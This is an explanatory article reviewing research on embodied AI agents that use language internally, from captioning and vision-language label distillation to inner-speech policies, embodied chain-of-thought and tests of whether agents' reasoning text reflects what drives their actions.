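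The experiments still leave open whether the captions had to be sentences. The instruction contains the word "drum", so the agent needs some training that connects the word with the object. A list of the objects in view might have worked just as well, without any grammar or any description of where things were. Yan and colleagues did not train an agent on such lists, or on a task without words, such as reconstructing the image. Mu (2022) did compare methods with and without language in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, and found that methods for encouraging agents to explore did 47–85% better when they used language.

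## Later experiments with agents that use language internally

Yan and colleagues called their study a first step. Their captions covered one image at a time, whereas people also talk to themselves about what has already happened and what to do next. The researchers therefore proposed studying speech that spans longer periods and its effects on planning and reasoning. They also warned that the method could easily carry over to real robots, which people could instruct to do harmful things, and advised extra caution in any real setting.

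A more practical problem was the captions themselves, since people had to write thousands of them for a single simulated house.

### Captions from a general model

A vision-language model is a large model trained on images and text that can describe a picture or answer questions about it. It can often name a banana in the Playhouse without any training on Playhouse captions. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) used a vision-language model called Flamingo to teach a Playhouse agent new words.

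The researchers first trained the agent by behavioural cloning on the 2021 recordings, leaving out every episode that mentioned any of ten objects, such as a plane, a racket or a banana. Then they put it in a room with all ten and told it about 10,000 times to lift an object, without specifying which. They showed Flamingo the final image of each attempt and asked, "What is this object?" If it answered "banana", they relabelled the recording as a response to "Lift a banana". They then trained the agent again on the relabelled recordings. This is a form of hindsight experience replay, in which whatever the agent did becomes an example of how to follow some instruction.

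Before the retraining, the agent lifted the requested object 7.1% of the time, which is near chance. Afterwards it succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 97.9% for an agent retrained on perfect labels from the simulator. When the question was changed to "What color is this object?", the agent learned colours instead. In a room with five objects of different colours, the success rate on instructions such as "Lift a red object" rose from 18.4% to 80.6%.

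These two experiments required no human-written captions. But the agent had already lifted bananas many times before it learned the word for them, so this was not zero-shot in the 2022 study's sense. Flamingo only named what was in the picture. The researchers supplied the word "lift" themselves, and because Flamingo saw only the last frame, the method could not teach a new movement.

Sumers and colleagues then tried to improve the labels by giving Flamingo 32 example images with the correct names. The labels became more accurate, but the agent got worse:

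| Flamingo's input | Labels containing the right name | Agent's success, all labels | Agent's success, most confident half of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Image, question and 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. Without examples, Flamingo might label a racket a "ping pong paddle", which did little harm because no test instruction used those words. With examples, it almost always used one of the ten names, even when the image was hard to make out, and it often named something in the background. It might then label a recording of the agent lifting a racket "Lift a chair", which teaches the agent that "chair" means a racket. The examples also made Flamingo's confidence a better predictor of whether a label was correct, so dropping the less confident half removed many of these harmful labels.

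Precision therefore matters most. Here it means the share of correct labels among those that name one of the ten objects. In a regression across the ten objects, precision had nearly ten times the effect of accuracy on the agent's success. This may help explain why the 2022 agent learned so little from the supervised caption model, whose captions often included drums that were not there.

A general model can also label objects differently from how researchers intend. When the researchers tried to teach the agent "food" and "toy", Flamingo often labelled the Playhouse's fruit as toys because it looked like toy fruit. The agent picked the right category only 60.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding example images to the prompt raised this to around 85%.

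### Speech that directs action

The 2022 agent did not use captions when choosing an action, although Yan and colleagues mention that captions could also serve as extra inputs. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) call the 2022 study the closest predecessor of their method, MIMIC, in which the agent's choice of action does depend on its speech.

Following Vygotsky, they also want the speech to be more about actions than objects, unlike the 2022 captions. It would be closer to "moving left to coordinate" than to "the box is on the left".

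To train MIMIC, the researchers show a vision-language model eight recordings of people doing the same task and ask it for phrases that distinguish what each person did. One such phrase begins "Grip the box from the right". Another model, CLIP, converts each phrase into a vector, m. One network then learns to generate vectors like these from the last few images, and another learns by behavioural cloning to choose an action a from the current state s and the vector:

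p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm

The integral averages over all the vectors the agent might generate. Different vectors can lead to different actions in the same situation, so the agent can reproduce the variety in how people behave.

While acting, the agent generates a new vector at fixed intervals and uses each one until the next. Its speech therefore extends over time, as Yan and colleagues had hoped. The agent produces vectors of the kind CLIP would make from words, but never the words themselves, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors' meaning is hard to recover.

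In one test, a simulated robot arm pushes a box until it lines up with another. An agent trained by ordinary behavioural cloning succeeded in 66% of attempts. The version of MIMIC tuned for success reached 80%, though its behaviour was a little less varied than the ordinary agent's. A version tuned for variety succeeded in 72% of attempts, and its behaviour was considerably more varied. When the agents had to work from camera images, success rates were much lower, at 18% for the ordinary agent and 22% for MIMIC.

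The researchers also used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The average reward rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in a cramped kitchen and from 215.8 to 227.6 in a layout where the players start with access to different stations. The partner in these games was a model of a human player, so the results do not show how well MIMIC would work with people.

Some of the improvement may come from tuning. MIMIC has settings that the ordinary agent lacks, such as how often to generate a new vector, and the researchers searched for the values that worked best.

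Trivedi and colleagues also replaced the language vectors with other kinds. Language worked best, but random vectors also beat the ordinary agent. Random vectors contain no information about the task, so some of MIMIC's advantage probably does not come from language. Perhaps holding any vector fixed for a while helps the agent stick to one way of doing the task instead of wavering between several. The gap between language and random vectors is therefore a better measure of language's contribution than the gap between language and the ordinary agent, and it is smaller. Vectors that stood for clusters of similar recordings did worse than random ones, so information about the behaviour was not enough to help by itself.

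A person can also steer MIMIC by typing a description of the behaviour they want, which replaces the agent's first vector. GPT-4o rated how well the resulting movements matched the descriptions, and the average ratings were between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o had also written the descriptions. Trivedi and colleagues warn that agents that behave convincingly like people could help someone deceive or manipulate others.

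MIMIC and the 2022 method address different problems, so MIMIC does not replace it. A phrase about gripping from the right would not teach an agent what a drum is, and Trivedi and colleagues did not test whether their agent could learn the name of a new object.

### Mumbling and working memory

Jeffrey Queißer and Jun Tani, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), studied a simpler kind of self-talk. SciTechDaily gives the title of their December 2025 paper in *Neural Computation* as *Working Memory and Self-Directed Inner Speech Enhance Multitask Generalization in Active Inference*. Their network had to hold a pattern in memory and then reproduce or reverse it. According to OIST's *AI learns better when it talks to itself*, networks generalised better on these tasks when they had several working-memory slots, which are temporary stores for pieces of information.

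The researchers then added "self-mumbling" targets, which trained the network to talk to itself a set number of times. This improved performance further, particularly when the network had to switch between tasks or carry out many steps. OIST adds that the system can learn from sparse data.

This mumbling may not resemble language very closely. The network has a linguistic layer, and a short language sequence identifies each task. But Cohen's *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans* reproduces a figure caption that describes the mumbling targets as introducing "the concept of counting and cardinality". That sounds more like keeping a tally than describing a scene or making a plan. A tally could well help with a long sequence of steps, much as people count under their breath, but the result is little evidence of whether sentences would help.

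### Whether the agent needs to produce the words

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Some robot models, which are vision-language models trained further to output movements, now do the same. Before each movement, they write a short text that may include a plan, the current subtask and the positions of objects. Writing this text slows them down. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), the models chose about one action per second when they wrote such text and more than three when they did not.

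Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether a robot model could learn from the text without having to write it later. For the variant that did best in simulation, they left the text out of some training examples so that the model could act with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, this variant succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for a model that always wrote its reasoning.

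They also tried other ways of using the text in training. None of the models in this table wrote any reasoning while acting, although the last one did process filler tokens:

| Training | Change in success compared with no reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Learn to write the reasoning first, then learn to act | +5.4% |
| Read the reasoning while learning to act, but never learn to write it | +2.9% |
| Learn to write the reasoning and to act at the same time, on separate examples | +1.9% |
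| Process meaningless filler tokens instead of reasoning | −3.8% |

The filler tokens gave the model extra computation but no extra information, and they made its performance worse, so the text seems to help because of its content. Random vectors did help in MIMIC, but they varied from one moment to the next and may have helped for a different reason.

The 2022 caption loss most resembles the third row, because the agent learned to caption and act at the same time. That row shows the smallest gain of the three that used real text. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model trained this way learns the two skills in largely separate parts of the network, so little of what it learns from the text affects its actions. If so, training one network on both skills does not guarantee that captions will improve behaviour. The drum captions may have helped much more because the agent had no other way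 to learn the word "drum", whereas Chen and colleagues' models had demonstrations of the LIBERO-90 tasks.

Writing out the reasoning still helped with real robots. In more varied tasks with a physical arm, including some with unfamiliar objects, the model that always wrote its reasoning did best. The variant trained with some text left out also did better when it wrote its reasoning. When it didn't, it was more likely to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the model to absorb the reasoning during training.

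The order of text and action also matters. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models at the carmaker Li Auto to choose a driving direction from road images. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of chosen directions that were correct with the share of correct directions that the model chose. Their strongest model scored 73.49% without reasoning text, 72.14% when it reasoned before deciding, and 74.50% when it decided first and explained afterwards. Reasoning first did help a weaker model, whose score rose from 63.73% to 68.89%.

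These models differed in training as well as output order, so a fairer comparison comes from a single model that Lin and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of both orders. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first. On LIBERO-90, a robot model succeeded 62.0% of the time without reasoning text, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the action first.

A model that acts before explaining cannot use its explanation to choose that action, so any advantage over a model without text must come from training, as it did with the 2022 captions. But the tasks were short, and Lin and colleagues did not test long-term planning, where working through the steps beforehand would seem most useful.

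### Whether the words report what drives the agent

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz's *Explainability via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) addressed the problem that an agent's explanation can sound sensible but have nothing to do with why it acted. They trained an agent in a simulated 3D world to communicate with itself across time, so that its messages helped to cause its later behaviour. People could then use the messages to understand and control the agent.

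The captions in the 2022 study do not have this role, so they are evidence of what the agent can recognise, but not of why it walked towards the bed.

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's words influence its actions by changing the reasoning that the driving model produced before deciding. When they replaced the reasoning with an unrelated text, the model's score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the reasoning but randomly reversed the words for directions, the score fell to 16.80%. The images were the same each time, so the model was largely following the direction in the text, even when that direction was wrong.

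The reasoning text strongly affected which command the model gave, but it had much less influence on a second task, in which the model had to plan the car's path to a target. With the unrelated text, the path's average distance from the correct one rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

The model drove best when it chose an action before writing its explanation, but then the explanation had no effect on the decision. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the text affected its driving, but a mistake in the text could override what the camera showed.

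Text can influence an action and still misdescribe the situation or leave out considerations that mattered. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Pinocchio to score whether a model's reasoning fits its surroundings and whether each step follows from the one before, then used the scores as a reward in further training. On a synthetic test set of unfamiliar situations, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to rare counterfactual scenarios as a leading existing model. This suggests that better-grounded reasoning can improve behaviour. It is less clear whether the reasoning became a truer report of how the model chose its actions, because text can be accurate and coherent while something else determines the movement. Foutter and colleagues describe the critic as a behavioural surrogate for faithfulness.

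DeepMind has also applied for a US patent on intra-agent speech (application 2025/0209340, dated June 2025). The application does not show that a patent was granted or that DeepMind has used the method in a product.
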